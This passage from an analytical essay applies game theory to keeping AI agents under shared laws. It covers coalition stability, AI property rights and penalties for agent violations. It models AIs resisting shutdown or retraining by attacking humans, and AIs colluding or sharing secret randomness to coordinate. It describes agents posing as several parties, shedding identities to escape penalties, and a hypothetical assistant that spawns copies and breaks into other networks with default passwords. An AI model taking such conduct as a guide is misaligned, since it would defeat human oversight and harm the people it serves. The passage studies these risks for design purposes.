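The core assumes that A and B can trust each other to divide what they seize. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) instead assumes that players can discuss anything beforehand but cannot make binding commitments, so they will keep an agreement, or go through with a plot against it, only if doing so serves their interests.

Robert Aumann had proposed a stricter test in 1959. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can make all its members better off by jointly changing what they do. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) uses a prisoner's dilemma to explain why this test is too strict. The game has the same structure as the choice A and B face without enforcement. In equilibrium, both take more than their shares. Both would do better if they kept to the law, so the equilibrium fails Aumann's test.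 But if they agreed to keep to the law, each could gain by breaking the agreement. Since neither would keep it, the agreement should not count against the equilibrium.

An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no player or coalition has a move that counts as a threat. A move by one player counts if the player gains from it. A joint move by two players counts only if both gain and neither would gain by then making a further move alone. A joint move by three or more counts only if they all gain and no single member or smaller group among them would then have a further move that counts.

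The idea can protect the laws from a takeover even at c = 0. Suppose that A has 40 units of power, B has 35 and C has 25. If A and B drive out C, only strength governs them, and A can take everything. B can foresee this, so it will refuse to join A. C will refuse to join either A or B for the same reason, so no two of them will combine to overturn the laws.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) analysed cases like this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* and found that the strongest party may be in the most danger. Suppose that a fourth group, D, joins the pool with 80 units of power. Nobody can safely join D in a plot, since D is stronger than any two of the others together. But A, B and C together have 100 of the 180 units, so they can expel D. They can do this safely because once D has gone, none of them can find a partner for a second plot.

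A designer would be unwise to rely on this. If A and B each had 37.5 units, neither could rob the other, and they could safely expel C. The laws' safety would depend on a difference of a few units in a quantity the designer can only estimate. A and B could also protect themselves by jointly building a third agent of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Another gap in the definition is that it covers only betrayal among the plotters themselves. In the cycle at c = 0, each pair broke up because one member left with the outsider. Coalition-proofness leaves out that kind of betrayal, so a plot might count as safe when it was not.

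Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders give an example in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3. Otherwise, player 3 wins a penny from each of them. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails. But players 1 and 2 can win by switching to tails together, and neither has any reason to betray the other. Every other equilibrium in which the players choose independently has a similar weakness.

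The game does have a stable agreement if players 1 and 2 can toss one coin in secret and both follow it, while player 3 chooses at random. Everyone then breaks even on average, and no coalition can do better. Two copies of an AI agent could do the same by sharing a secret random number. A designer therefore needs to know which agents can coordinate in private to work out which agreements are stable.

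Moreno and Wooders also prove that if each player repeatedly discards every choice that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and only one outcome is left, that outcome is coalition-proof. When the laws are enforced, compliance by A and B is the outcome left, so it is coalition-proof even if they discuss the matter at length beforehand. But neither of them can abolish the enforcers in that game, so the result does not rule out a takeover.

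### Procedures, and who chooses them

In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), Kenneth Shepsle proposed another explanation for stability. Legislatures rarely vote on everything at once. They give each committee its own subject, and they often require amendments to keep to the subject of the bill. If every vote concerns one number, each vote can have a stable result, as the vote on penalties did. The legislature can then settle on a policy that no single vote would change, even though a majority would prefer a policy that changed several of the numbers at once. Shepsle called such a policy a structure-induced equilibrium.

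For the pool, the designer could require separate votes on the size of the penalty and the length of jobs. This would stop A and C from trading concessions on one for the other. Separate votes would protect the shares less, because raising A's share means lowering someone else's.

Riker (1980) objected in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* that people choose procedures too, and those who lose under a procedure have a reason to change it. If A and C want a package that the rules forbid, and their majority is also enough to change the rules, they can first vote to abolish the rule against packages, so the procedure only adds a step. Riker still thought institutions were worth studying. He called them "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants", and expected them to change more slowly than opinions about particular policies.

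Shepsle's later essay *The Rules of the Game* (2016) contrasts two views of institutions. The economist Douglass North treated them as rules that people make and then follow. Andrew Schotter and Randall Calvert treated the rules as part of a larger equilibrium, so they last only while people find it worthwhile to follow them. Shepsle notes that this second view answers Riker's concern. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) asks whether rules are a firm enough basis for studying institutions, given that people break, reinterpret and revise them.

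Riker's objection seems right wherever a coalition can change the procedure as easily as the laws. A procedure makes a difference if changing it is slow or difficult, or if the coalition fears what would follow. The rulers in the example of absolutism had the power and a reason to reform, and held back only because they expected to lose control afterwards.

Software designers have an advantage here over the founders of human institutions because they can regiment a procedure, for instance by building a voting system that rejects any proposal on two subjects. Among agents that cannot alter the voting system, the procedure is fixed, as Shepsle's theory requires. Riker's objection still applies to those who can alter it. The OpenAI agents that turned a package cache into a message board in July 2026 show that those may include agents the designer meant to keep out.

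### Theories written for software agents

Computer scientists have asked related questions about agents designed by different people. Tennenholtz showed why a law that leaves agents some choice can be more stable than one that specifies exactly what each must do, though his stable social laws protect only against an agent that deviates alone. His example involves investments, but the reasoning applies equally to computing.

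Suppose the law tells agent A to run its jobs on machine 1 and agent B to use machine 2. B also has two forbidden programs that steal computing time. The first works only if A is on machine 1, and the second only if A is on machine 2. B gets 1 by obeying, 2 by running the program that works and 0 by running the other. Since the law puts A on machine 1, B can get 2 by running the first program. If the law instead lets both agents use either machine and bans only the stealing programs, B can't be sure which program will work, so by breaking the law it would risk getting 0 instead of a certain 1.

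This deters B if B judges each choice by its worst possible outcome. Tennenholtz defends this assumption with the example of an agent that must be sure of delivering the results it has contracted to deliver. He also shows that laws can be more stable than exact instructions when agents try to minimise regret, which is how much better they could have done with hindsight. But an agent that judges choices by their average outcome may act differently. If the right program were worth 10 and each machine were equally likely, stealing would be worth 5 on average, and B would break the law.

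Finding a stable law of this kind is NP-complete, like finding a useful social law in Shoham and Tennenholtz's earlier model. It becomes much easier when one agent has far fewer strategies than the other. If A has 10 strategies and B has 1,000, the designer can go through all 1,023 ways of leaving A at least one strategy and check whether each can be combined with some restriction on B to form a stable law. If both agents had 1,000 strategies, there would be far too many combinations to check.

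*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) includes each agent's decision to obey in its model. A system is a set of states and the moves between them, and a law is a list of forbidden moves that leaves at least one legal move in every state. Each agent has a ranked list of goals and values a system by the rank of the highest goal that the system guarantees. Before entering the system, each agent decides once whether to comply with the law.

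Their main example has two agents and one resource that they cannot share. Whoever holds it can keep it or hand it over. The law forbids either agent to keep it for more than one step at a time, so they have to take turns. The table shows how many places each agent moves up its list of goals compared with having no law.

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
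| Agent 1 does not comply | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents gain if both comply, but each does even better by keeping the resource while the other hands it over, so universal compliance is not an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium for only one agent to comply, because that agent would get 0 even if it stopped complying. A law that benefits both agents when both comply can therefore still leave one exploiting the other.

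The law in this model has no penalty. If breaking it alone moved an agent down two places on its list, the agent would gain 1 by breaking it and 2 by complying, so both agents would comply. Ågotnes and colleagues call a law a Nash implementation if it is an equilibrium for everyone to comply. Checking whether a given law qualifies is quick, but deciding whether any such law exists is NP-complete, even with two agents.

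A designer could extend the model to coalitions fairly easily. Ågotnes and colleagues already define what happens if any set of agents stops complying, but they test stability for only one agent at a time. The designer could run the same test for every coalition strong enough to matter. This would cover only coalitions that break the law, so the designer would also have to add the option of replacing the law.

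### What the theories assume about the agents

These theories can lead to different conclusions about the same laws, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what the parties know and whether they can bind themselves.

| Theory | What the parties need to know | Whether they can make binding agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Core | What each coalition could seize, including c | Yes, plotters keep to the division they agreed |
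| Majority-rule instability | Which of two policies they prefer | Only for the vote at hand |
| Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin | Who gains and who has power under every constitution | No, the powerful can always change their minds |
| Coalition-proof equilibrium | What everyone gains from each outcome | No, but they can talk beforehand |
| Stable social laws | Both agents' possible actions and their own payoffs | No |
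| Normative system games | Their own goals, and enough about others to predict compliance | No |

AI agents may fit the last column poorly. In 2004, Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. *Program Equilibrium*, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, gives the example of a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it. If the program defects otherwise, two players who both submit it in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate without an enforcer, because a player that changed its program to cheat would cause the other to defect.

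If A and B could bind themselves in this way to a split of 0.55 and 0.45, B would no longer have to fear A's extra strength. Distrust would stop protecting C, and the designer would have to rely on the core, which requires c to be at least a third. Current LLM agents would find it hard to bind themselves this way. Two agents with identical weights can have different instructions and memories, so A would have to verify much more than B's code. Still, laws that satisfy the core are safer than laws that depend on distrust, because they would survive if the agents learned to trust one another.

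The argument also assumes that agents are patient, which is doubtful. The rulers kept absolutism because they cared about the years after the reform. An agent that will stop running in twenty minutes may not care what happens later, unless it is working for a person or company that does. The recruiters in the July incident looked for agents that had little of their budget left and so had less to lose from a risky experiment. A designer who relies on agents' foresight should ask how long each agent expects to benefit from the laws.

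The theories also assume that parties recognise a profitable change and act on it. However, the LLM agents in the shared fishery rarely enacted laws that they knew would save the group, so laws might last longer among current agents than the theories predict. But an agent's habits may change when its operator replaces the model, while the incentives stay the same.

Finally, every theory assumes a fixed list of parties. Suppose that c is exactly a third and the designer gives each group an equal share. If A can pass itself off as two groups, the scheduler will divide the pool into four parts and A will get half. B and C will share the other half, although together they could seize two thirds. They would therefore gain by overturning laws that were stable for three groups, but the designer's records would show four groups with equal shares.

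## Protecting weak parties, humans included

In the earlier examples, C's power protected it. C had 25 units, enough to help either A or B overturn the laws, so stable laws had to give it a share unless c was 0.50 or more. Now suppose C has no power, so it can't help anyone overturn the laws or stop anyone who tries. Humans could end up in C's position if AI agents did nearly all the work and enforcing. So could older AI models once newer ones had outclassed them.

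### How much a powerless party can keep

Let the total value be 1 and let C's share under the laws be *s*, so that A and B hold 1 − *s* between them. If they exclude C, they destroy c and divide the remaining 1 − c. They have no reason to do this as long as

1 − *s* ≥ 1 − c, which means *s* ≤ c.

If A and B would lose 0.10 by excluding C, C can safely keep up to 0.10. If the laws gave C 0.25, A and B would gain a net 0.15 by excluding C and taking everything it had.

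The condition does not guarantee C a share. Laws that gave C nothing would also be stable, because nobody able to overturn them would want to. C therefore needs someone to write a share for it into the laws, and needs c to be large enough for C to keep that share.

A and B might also take C's share a little at a time. If they lost only 0.01 by taking 0.05, they would come out 0.04 ahead, even if excluding C completely would not benefit them. C is safe only if A and B would lose at least as much by taking any part of its share as that part is worth. They lose almost nothing by holding an ordinary vote, so a designer who wants to protect C has to prevent such votes from reducing its share.

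Even a small chance of winning a fight would help C. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each more than that. The table extends this example to a weaker C, assuming that the winner takes whatever survives.

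| C's chance of winning | Least C would accept rather than fight | Most A and B would let C keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 per cent | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| None | 0 | 0.20 |

Whether AIs would leave humans' property alone depends largely on c, how much they would lose by taking it. Fighting destroys things, and the winners lose whatever the excluded party would have gone on producing for them. Other parties may also lose confidence that the laws will protect them. Salib and Goldstein put most weight on lost production, while Guive Assadi, who writes about AI and property, puts most weight on lost confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that neither loss would restrain AIs far more capable than people.

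### Turning a conflict into trade

Salib and Goldstein start from present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. They assume the AI pursues long-term goals that only partly match its developer's. If it shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the developer gains by switching it off or retraining it. The AI would then achieve little of what it wants, so it has a reason to resist.

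They model this as a game between "humans" and "AIs". Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. AIs attack by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each cell shows the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

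Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with legal penalties would make little difference, because they already expect humans to destroy them if they can.

The law could instead protect AIs from the worst treatment, such as deletion, while still letting humans make them work. Salib and Goldstein represent this with a second table.

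| | Humans exploit AIs | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The only equilibrium is now for humans to exploit the AIs and for the AIs to obey. This avoids a war, but it is fragile. The AIs must get more than 1,000 or they will attack. Humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will prefer to leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would then gain by attacking. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 to divide. If an unopposed attack by humans were worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, no protection of this kind would work. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the protection whenever it became burdensome, and the AIs would expect them to.

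Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs the right to make contracts, because trade creates value that both sides can share. In their example of a sale, a court makes whoever breaks the contract compensate the other party, and both parties lose a little to legal costs.

| Buyer | Seller | Without contract law: buyer, seller | With contract law: buyer, seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
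| does not pay | delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| pays | does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| does not pay | does not deliver | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without contract law, the buyer and seller would each do better by cheating, so no sale would take place. Contract law makes keeping the deal the better choice for both. AIs would also need property rights, or someone could confiscate whatever they earned. And they would need tort rights, which let the victim of a wrongful injury sue for compensation, or people could threaten them into accepting bad bargains.

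A contract not to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on ordinary deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In their game, each side chooses every day between trading and attacking. A trade gives each side 3 points and lets the game continue, while an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, which is more than it could have got from an unopposed attack.

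| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Neither side gains by attacking if each expects the other to trade, but if each expects an attack, both still attack, since a payoff of 1,000 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for everyone but risky for anyone who does it alone. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights early would help both sides expect trade. While AIs are still weak, humans could exploit them, so humans would be giving something up by granting them rights, which would be more convincing than a promise.

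The result also depends on patience. If an AI counts later payoffs for less, so that each trade is worth δ times the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ). This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, and otherwise no number of trades is enough. An AI that traded once a day would have to value a payoff a year away at more than about 80 per cent of the same payoff today, and one that traded once a week at more than about 97 per cent. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting and say that including it would in general only mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only when δ is above the threshold.

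The model also favours peace by assuming that a side that attacks after years of trading ends with a total of 5,000, as if the attack wiped out everything it had earned before. An attack would presumably not take away the computing time a real AI had already used. The AI would then compare the 5,000 only with the value of the trades still to come, and would attack if it knew that few remained. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation depends on there being no fixed last round.

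In an interview, Filan asked Salib why reputation could not serve the same purpose without new laws, since customers can warn others about an airline that cheats them. Salib replied that reputation can support trade without law mainly in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. In the wider economy, he said, reputation builds on law. Apple would find it hard to profit from its reputation if anyone who knew its passwords could legally empty its bank accounts.

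### AIs that are too weak or too strong

The argument applies only to AIs of what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power. Such an AI has some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in a war. Humans can reliably control weaker AIs, so giving them rights would do little to make people safer. Much stronger AIs could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves, and rights would not restrain them.

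Salib and Goldstein think this middle range is wide, partly because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them to look after its servers so that it can use its computing power for something more valuable.

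This works only if people can live without whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of specialised chips can pay people in energy or medicine and save its chips for other work. But an AI short of energy competes with people for the energy they need to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would want to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that trade would protect people in either case. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AIs that think much faster than humans would see people as little more than statues, not worth including in trade or treaties. Comparative advantage only partly answers this, because it shows that even a slow worker can be worth hiring but not that the worker's labor is worth more than everything the worker owns. In the bound, trade adds the value of humans' future work to *c*, which has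 to be at least *s*. If humans owned 25% of all wealth and their work added 1%, an AI that excluded them would gain 25% and lose 1%.

Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to keep c high. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to spend their earnings on weapons or political influence. It would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not yet have harmed anyone. People could also build an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over. That might hurt the AIs much more than people, but setting it off by accident would be dangerous.

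Salib and Goldstein cite research on India as evidence that trade prevents violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in earlier centuries have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade changes what people want from their neighbours. But they come from human groups that had similar abilities and could hurt each other, so they are weaker evidence about a party with little to sell and no means of defence.

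### The fear of being next

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, offers a defence that would hold even if human work became worthless. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He imagines that people might one day live entirely on what they own. He thinks AIs would still respect that property if they owned property under the same laws, because taking people's property would make every other owner less secure.

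Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next. People work and invest less when they expect to lose what they earn, so there would be less to buy, even for owners whose property nobody touched.

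Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks took over Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A world war and a civil war must account for some of the decline. The Bolsheviks also took from almost every kind of owner, so the case is evidence that a general attack on property is ruinous. It is weaker evidence that taking from one group that everyone can recognise would be.

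Assadi's reply is that owners need a rule that they all expect one another to follow. He calls the security of property a focal point, meaning an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. To rob humans safely, AIs would have to settle on a different rule about whose property counts. He considers three:

- **Property for one dominant AI.** A single AI could rob everyone without alarming anyone it needed. Assadi thinks this would require very rapid self-improvement by AI software, to which he gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance.
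- **Property for AIs with exceptional powers of coordination.** Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people, but not perfectly. They would still have secrets and find some promises hard to guarantee. If two AIs jointly built a third to enforce a deal, one of them might hide a flaw in it.
- **Property for AIs only.** Assadi sees no reason for AIs to divide the world this way rather than into alliances of AIs and people, unless humans deny rights to all AIs and so give them a common grievance.

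He adds that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but does not seize his stall. However, both are subject to a government stronger than either, and humans would lack that protection if AIs did the enforcing.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could easily settle on a property rule that left humans out. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not think he was a thief who might rob you. Two AIs could likewise agree on what belonged to each of them without agreeing that most of the Earth belonged to people. They point out that humans did not respect the property of dodos, and until fairly recently often did not respect the property of people from other cultures.

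Assadi replies that animals have never observed a rule against killing or stealing, so humans do not break a mutual arrangement by eating them. People can make agreements with AIs and keep them, which hens cannot do with people. But that difference would not explain why people so often robbed other people who could also make agreements.

The United States signed treaties with the Cherokee, then took their land in the nineteenth century. Assadi argues that this went against even the government's own interests, because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers and the wars that followed were costly. But settlers still respected one another's property, so it was clear enough who had rights and who didn't that most owners didn't fear being next. He accepts that taking all of Tasmania may have served the colonists' interests, since they shared no legal system with the Tasmanians and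 found no authority to negotiate with. He concludes from this that people will be safest if many kinds of AI join human institutions gradually, and in most danger if a separate and much stronger society of AIs appears suddenly.

Filan gives a more precise version of the objection in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. AIs could agree to take property only from those who no longer produced anything, so an AI that still did useful work would have nothing to fear. Assadi answers that a working AI may expect newer models to replace it one day. If it has savings by then, it will be in the same position as the humans were, and will regret having helped set a precedent for taking property from those who no longer produce anything.

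This would not deter AIs that were sure they would never become obsolete. To deter those, Assadi relies on how weaker AIs would react. Filan supposes that the strongest AIs do 60 per cent of all work, weaker ones do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the strongest took everything humans owned, the weaker ones might stop working or demand higher pay. If they did a quarter less work, total output would fall by about 10 per cent, so the bound would protect humans with a share of up to 10 per cent. A complete strike would protect a share of up to 40 per cent.

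Filan points out that the strongest AIs could respond by destroying the weaker ones and running copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thinks that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap models might always be the best choice for repetitive work. Both agree that it is an open question how easy computers will be to destroy.

The strike also depends on what the weaker AIs believe. If the strongest AIs could prove that they would move against humans but not against weaker AIs, the weaker AIs would have no reason to strike. Assadi's argument needs the AIs to remain somewhat unsure of one another, so Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that AIs might inspect one another's minds is a serious problem for it, even if the AIs never merge.

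Filan also asks why any company would build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi thinks the company would have to train the AI to want to repay the cost of its training, which would give the company a commercial reason to get the AI's goals right. Filan objects that a company able to do that could presumably make the AI safe in other ways, so property rights would add little. Assadi answers that the first AIs may be easy to align while later generations drift away from what people wanted, in which case property rights would be a second line of defence. As a compromise, he suggests the company could own part of the AI's earnings.

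### A stake in existing law

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, reaches a similar conclusion. If AIs outcompete people at all work, he argues, people will depend on shares in companies and on governments that tax AIs, and both are worth something only if existing laws survive. He thinks it naive to rely on every future AI loving humanity enough to hand over its surplus, just as Peru would not base a trade deal with China on every Chinese leader loving Peru. He therefore wants AIs to have a stake in today's laws.

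He compares humans to pensioners. In the United States, he says, roughly a fifth of a six-figure income goes to old people the earner has never met. Few earners would give that much voluntarily, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or moving abroad would be worse. At a tax rate of 99 per cent, many would leave. The bound relies on the same reasoning, since an earner puts up with a tax as long as escaping it would be worse.

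Patel thinks escape would put the first advanced AIs at a disadvantage because humans own the computers, factories and power contracts. AIs that set up on their own would grow more slowly than those that leased what they needed from people. This seems plausible while AIs still need to lease such things, but that dependence would not protect people once AIs could build their own factories.

A reader commenting on Dwarkesh's post objects that groups rarely keep their political power after losing their economic power, and gives the European aristocracy as an example. Pensioners differ in that they vote and the workers who support them expect to grow old. AIs would have a similar reason to support humans only if they expected to become obsolete themselves, as Assadi suggests.

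Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a city run by mice. The city's founders give the mice most of the property and let them make the important decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. The law requires the human residents to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares say this arrangement is so far from any equilibrium that one can predict the residents will take over without knowing when or how.

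The bound may explain why the example is so persuasive. The mice own nearly everything, so *s* is close to 1, and the residents would lose almost nothing by removing them. Laws that left the mice one barn might last much longer, particularly if taking the barn were more trouble than it was worth. Humans currently own nearly everything too. Powerless humans who still held 90 per cent of all wealth would be safe only if excluding them destroyed at least 90 per cent of it. Assadi and Patel's arguments are therefore more convincing as a defence of a modest human share than of the present one.

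A designer can use the same idea to protect C. If the scheduler records every group's share in one ledger and cannot suspend an individual account, A and B can rob C only by disabling the ledger that also protects them. This raises c without giving C any power. It works only while A and B can't rewrite the ledger or set up another one without C, so the designer has to regiment the ledger and keep A and B from changing the software.

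### Experiments with unequal players

Researchers have tested people who differ in wealth, productivity or power to punish, but the differences were all smaller than those in the argument about humans and AIs.

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) studies players who repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a common fund. The game multiplies what they put in and divides the result equally, so each player is tempted to contribute nothing and live off the others. Players keep contributing because the others might stop if they didn't.

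Suppose that A and C have 1 unit between them each round and the game multiplies contributions by 1.6. If both put in everything, each gets 0.80. If neither puts in anything, each keeps what it started with. When A starts with 0.60, it prefers full cooperation. When A starts with 0.90, it prefers that neither contribute, so C's threat to stop contributing has no effect, however patient A is. In Hauser and colleagues' general model, too, extreme inequality prevents cooperation.

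They also found that unequal wealth can help cooperation when players differ in productivity. Suppose one player starts with 0.75 and the other with 0.25, and the game multiplies one player's contributions by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3, then splits the total equally. If the more productive player is richer, full cooperation gives each player 0.875, which is more than either started with. If the less productive player is richer, full cooperation gives each only 0.725, so the richer player would rather keep its 0.75.

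Hauser and colleagues then varied wealth and productivity in an experiment with people. Total earnings were highest when the more productive player also had more money. When the less productive player had more, cooperation soon broke down. This is awkward for anyone hoping to protect humans, because humans are likely to be the wealthier but less productive party.

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) examined unequal power to punish in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*. Participants contributed to a common fund and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some groups, certain members could do more damage with the same payment. A strong punisher might, for example, pay 1 to take 4 from someone, while a weak one who paid 1 took only 2.

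The researchers compared these groups with others in which everyone could punish equally well, adjusting for differences in average effectiveness. The unequal groups cooperated just as much and were as efficient. Their strong members contributed about as much as the weak ones, but punished more and ended with higher earnings. Unequal enforcers can therefore sustain a law that benefits everyone, at least when the weaker ones can still punish, but a designer should not expect them to share the benefits equally.

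In both experiments, the experimenters gave the weak a protection that C lacks. They controlled the game and paid everyone at the end, so no participant could take another's starting money or expel anyone from the group. They were in effect an enforcer far stronger than any player, with no interest in robbing the weak. The participants were also people of broadly similar ability, playing for modest sums.

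A designer also cannot simply extend the results to larger differences. In the example with A and C, cooperation is worthwhile for A only until its share passes 0.80. A designer who saw A cooperate at 0.60, or even at 0.75, would have no warning of what it would do at 0.90.

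## Detecting violations and setting penalties

A ledger that records C's share does not stop A from stealing it. If A's agents can run jobs on machines that the ledger assigns to C, C owns 25 units but can use fewer. The designer has to make such violations impossible or unprofitable.

### Blocking an action or punishing it

Payments are a simple case for regimentation. In the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose, the agent in charge would give each subordinate a digital token listing what it may do. One token might let an agent inspect network settings but not change them, while another might let it spend up to $100. If an agent with a $100 token tried to spend $150, the bank's software would refuse the payment, as it refuses a credit card charge over the limit, so nobody would have to catch the agent.

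Collusion is harder to block. In Pierucci and colleagues' market experiment, each LLM firm could choose any quantities within its capacity. A program then analyzed the market and fined firms that seemed to have divided it between them. Forbidding certain quantities would not have worked, because a firm that makes one product cheaply will make more of it even without colluding.

Regimentation also blocks useful exceptions. If A needs 45 units one morning and B has left 10 idle, a hard quota wastes computing time by keeping A from using them. If A could overrun and pay a fine, it would do so only when the job was worth more than the fine. But a fine cannot bring back records that an agent has deleted. It seems best to regiment actions that are easy to define and hard to reverse, and to use penalties for the rest.

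### When a penalty deters

A penalty has to cost a violator more, on average, than the violation gains, and it costs the violator nothing if it falls on someone else. Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *p* the chance that someone detects it, *r* the chance that the penalty then reaches the right agent, and *S* the size of the penalty. The law deters the agent if

*p* × *r* × *S* > *g*.

Pierucci and colleagues leave out *r*, which makes sense in a market with two firms that cannot change their names. In an open population, *r* may matter most.

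Suppose that *g* is 10, *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.4. A violator then loses something only one time in five, so *S* must exceed 50 to deter it. An agent that has only 40 units to lose will break the law, because its average loss would be at most 8, less than the 10 it gains. A fine of 500 would not deter it either, since the enforcers could still collect only 40.

The designer can deter this agent by improving either detection or identification.

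| What the designer does | *p* | *r* | *S* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50 |
| Reads the meters more often | 0.8 | 0.4 | 31.3 |
| Makes agents sign their jobs | 0.5 | 0.8 | 25 |
| Does both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 15.6 |

A loss of 40 is enough in every row but the top one. The designer could also reduce *g*. If the scheduler cut off large overruns, so that no agent could gain more than 7 from a violation, the expected loss of 8 would be enough without any change to the meters. Regimentation can therefore make enforcement work even if it only blocks the worst violations.

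Penalizing innocent agents also weakens deterrence. Suppose that an agent that obeys the law has a 0.05 chance of being penalized for another agent's violation. If breaking the law raises its chance of a penalty to 0.20, only the difference of 0.15 deters it, and *S* must exceed 66.7. A designer who accepts weaker evidence to raise *p* may therefore reduce deterrence.

All this assumes that AI agents respond to incentives. Arbel and colleagues argue that they do, because an agent that pursues a goal already adjusts to costs. If its hardware is slow, for example, it may move the work to the cloud. A fine is another cost, and the agent can respond to it without feeling anything. This is plausible for capable agents that know about the penalty, but an agent that misjudges *p* will respond to its mistaken estimate.

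### Agents that leave their penalties behind

Arbel and colleagues imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to test nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI visits because some of the AIs had used default passwords to route the household's traffic through other networks, including a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist, the other systems say they followed instructions, and nobody claims the agent named on the authorisation.

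The authorities detected the violation, but *r*, their chance of penalising the AI that committed it, is close to 0, so even an enormous penalty would not have deterred the AI.

Törnberg warned about copying and renaming agents, both of which lower *r*. An agent can also finish its work and stop running before anyone reads the meters. Enforcers who find the right program may still punish the wrong agent, because what counts as one agent depends on whose goals the penalty would set back.

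*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "identity shedding", in which an agent discards its reputation, debts and penalties but keeps its money, its abilities and what it has learned. People do something similar with shell companies, but more slowly. The paper proposes giving each agent a permanent, non-transferable credential. It compares agents to ships, which maritime law has long held liable in their own right, even when their owners are far away or unknown.

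Even if a credential lets enforcers identify the right copy of an agent, they still need something valuable to take from it. Seizing a ship hurts its owner because the ship is expensive and nobody can copy it, whereas a copy of an agent may cost almost nothing.

### Deposits, registration and liable operators

One solution is to require a deposit. Suppose an agent must leave 60 units with the scheduler before it can run a job, and forfeits them if the enforcers find that it broke the law. Even if *r* stays at 0.4, the expected loss is 12, more than the gain of 10. Taking a new name also becomes expensive, because each name needs its own deposit.

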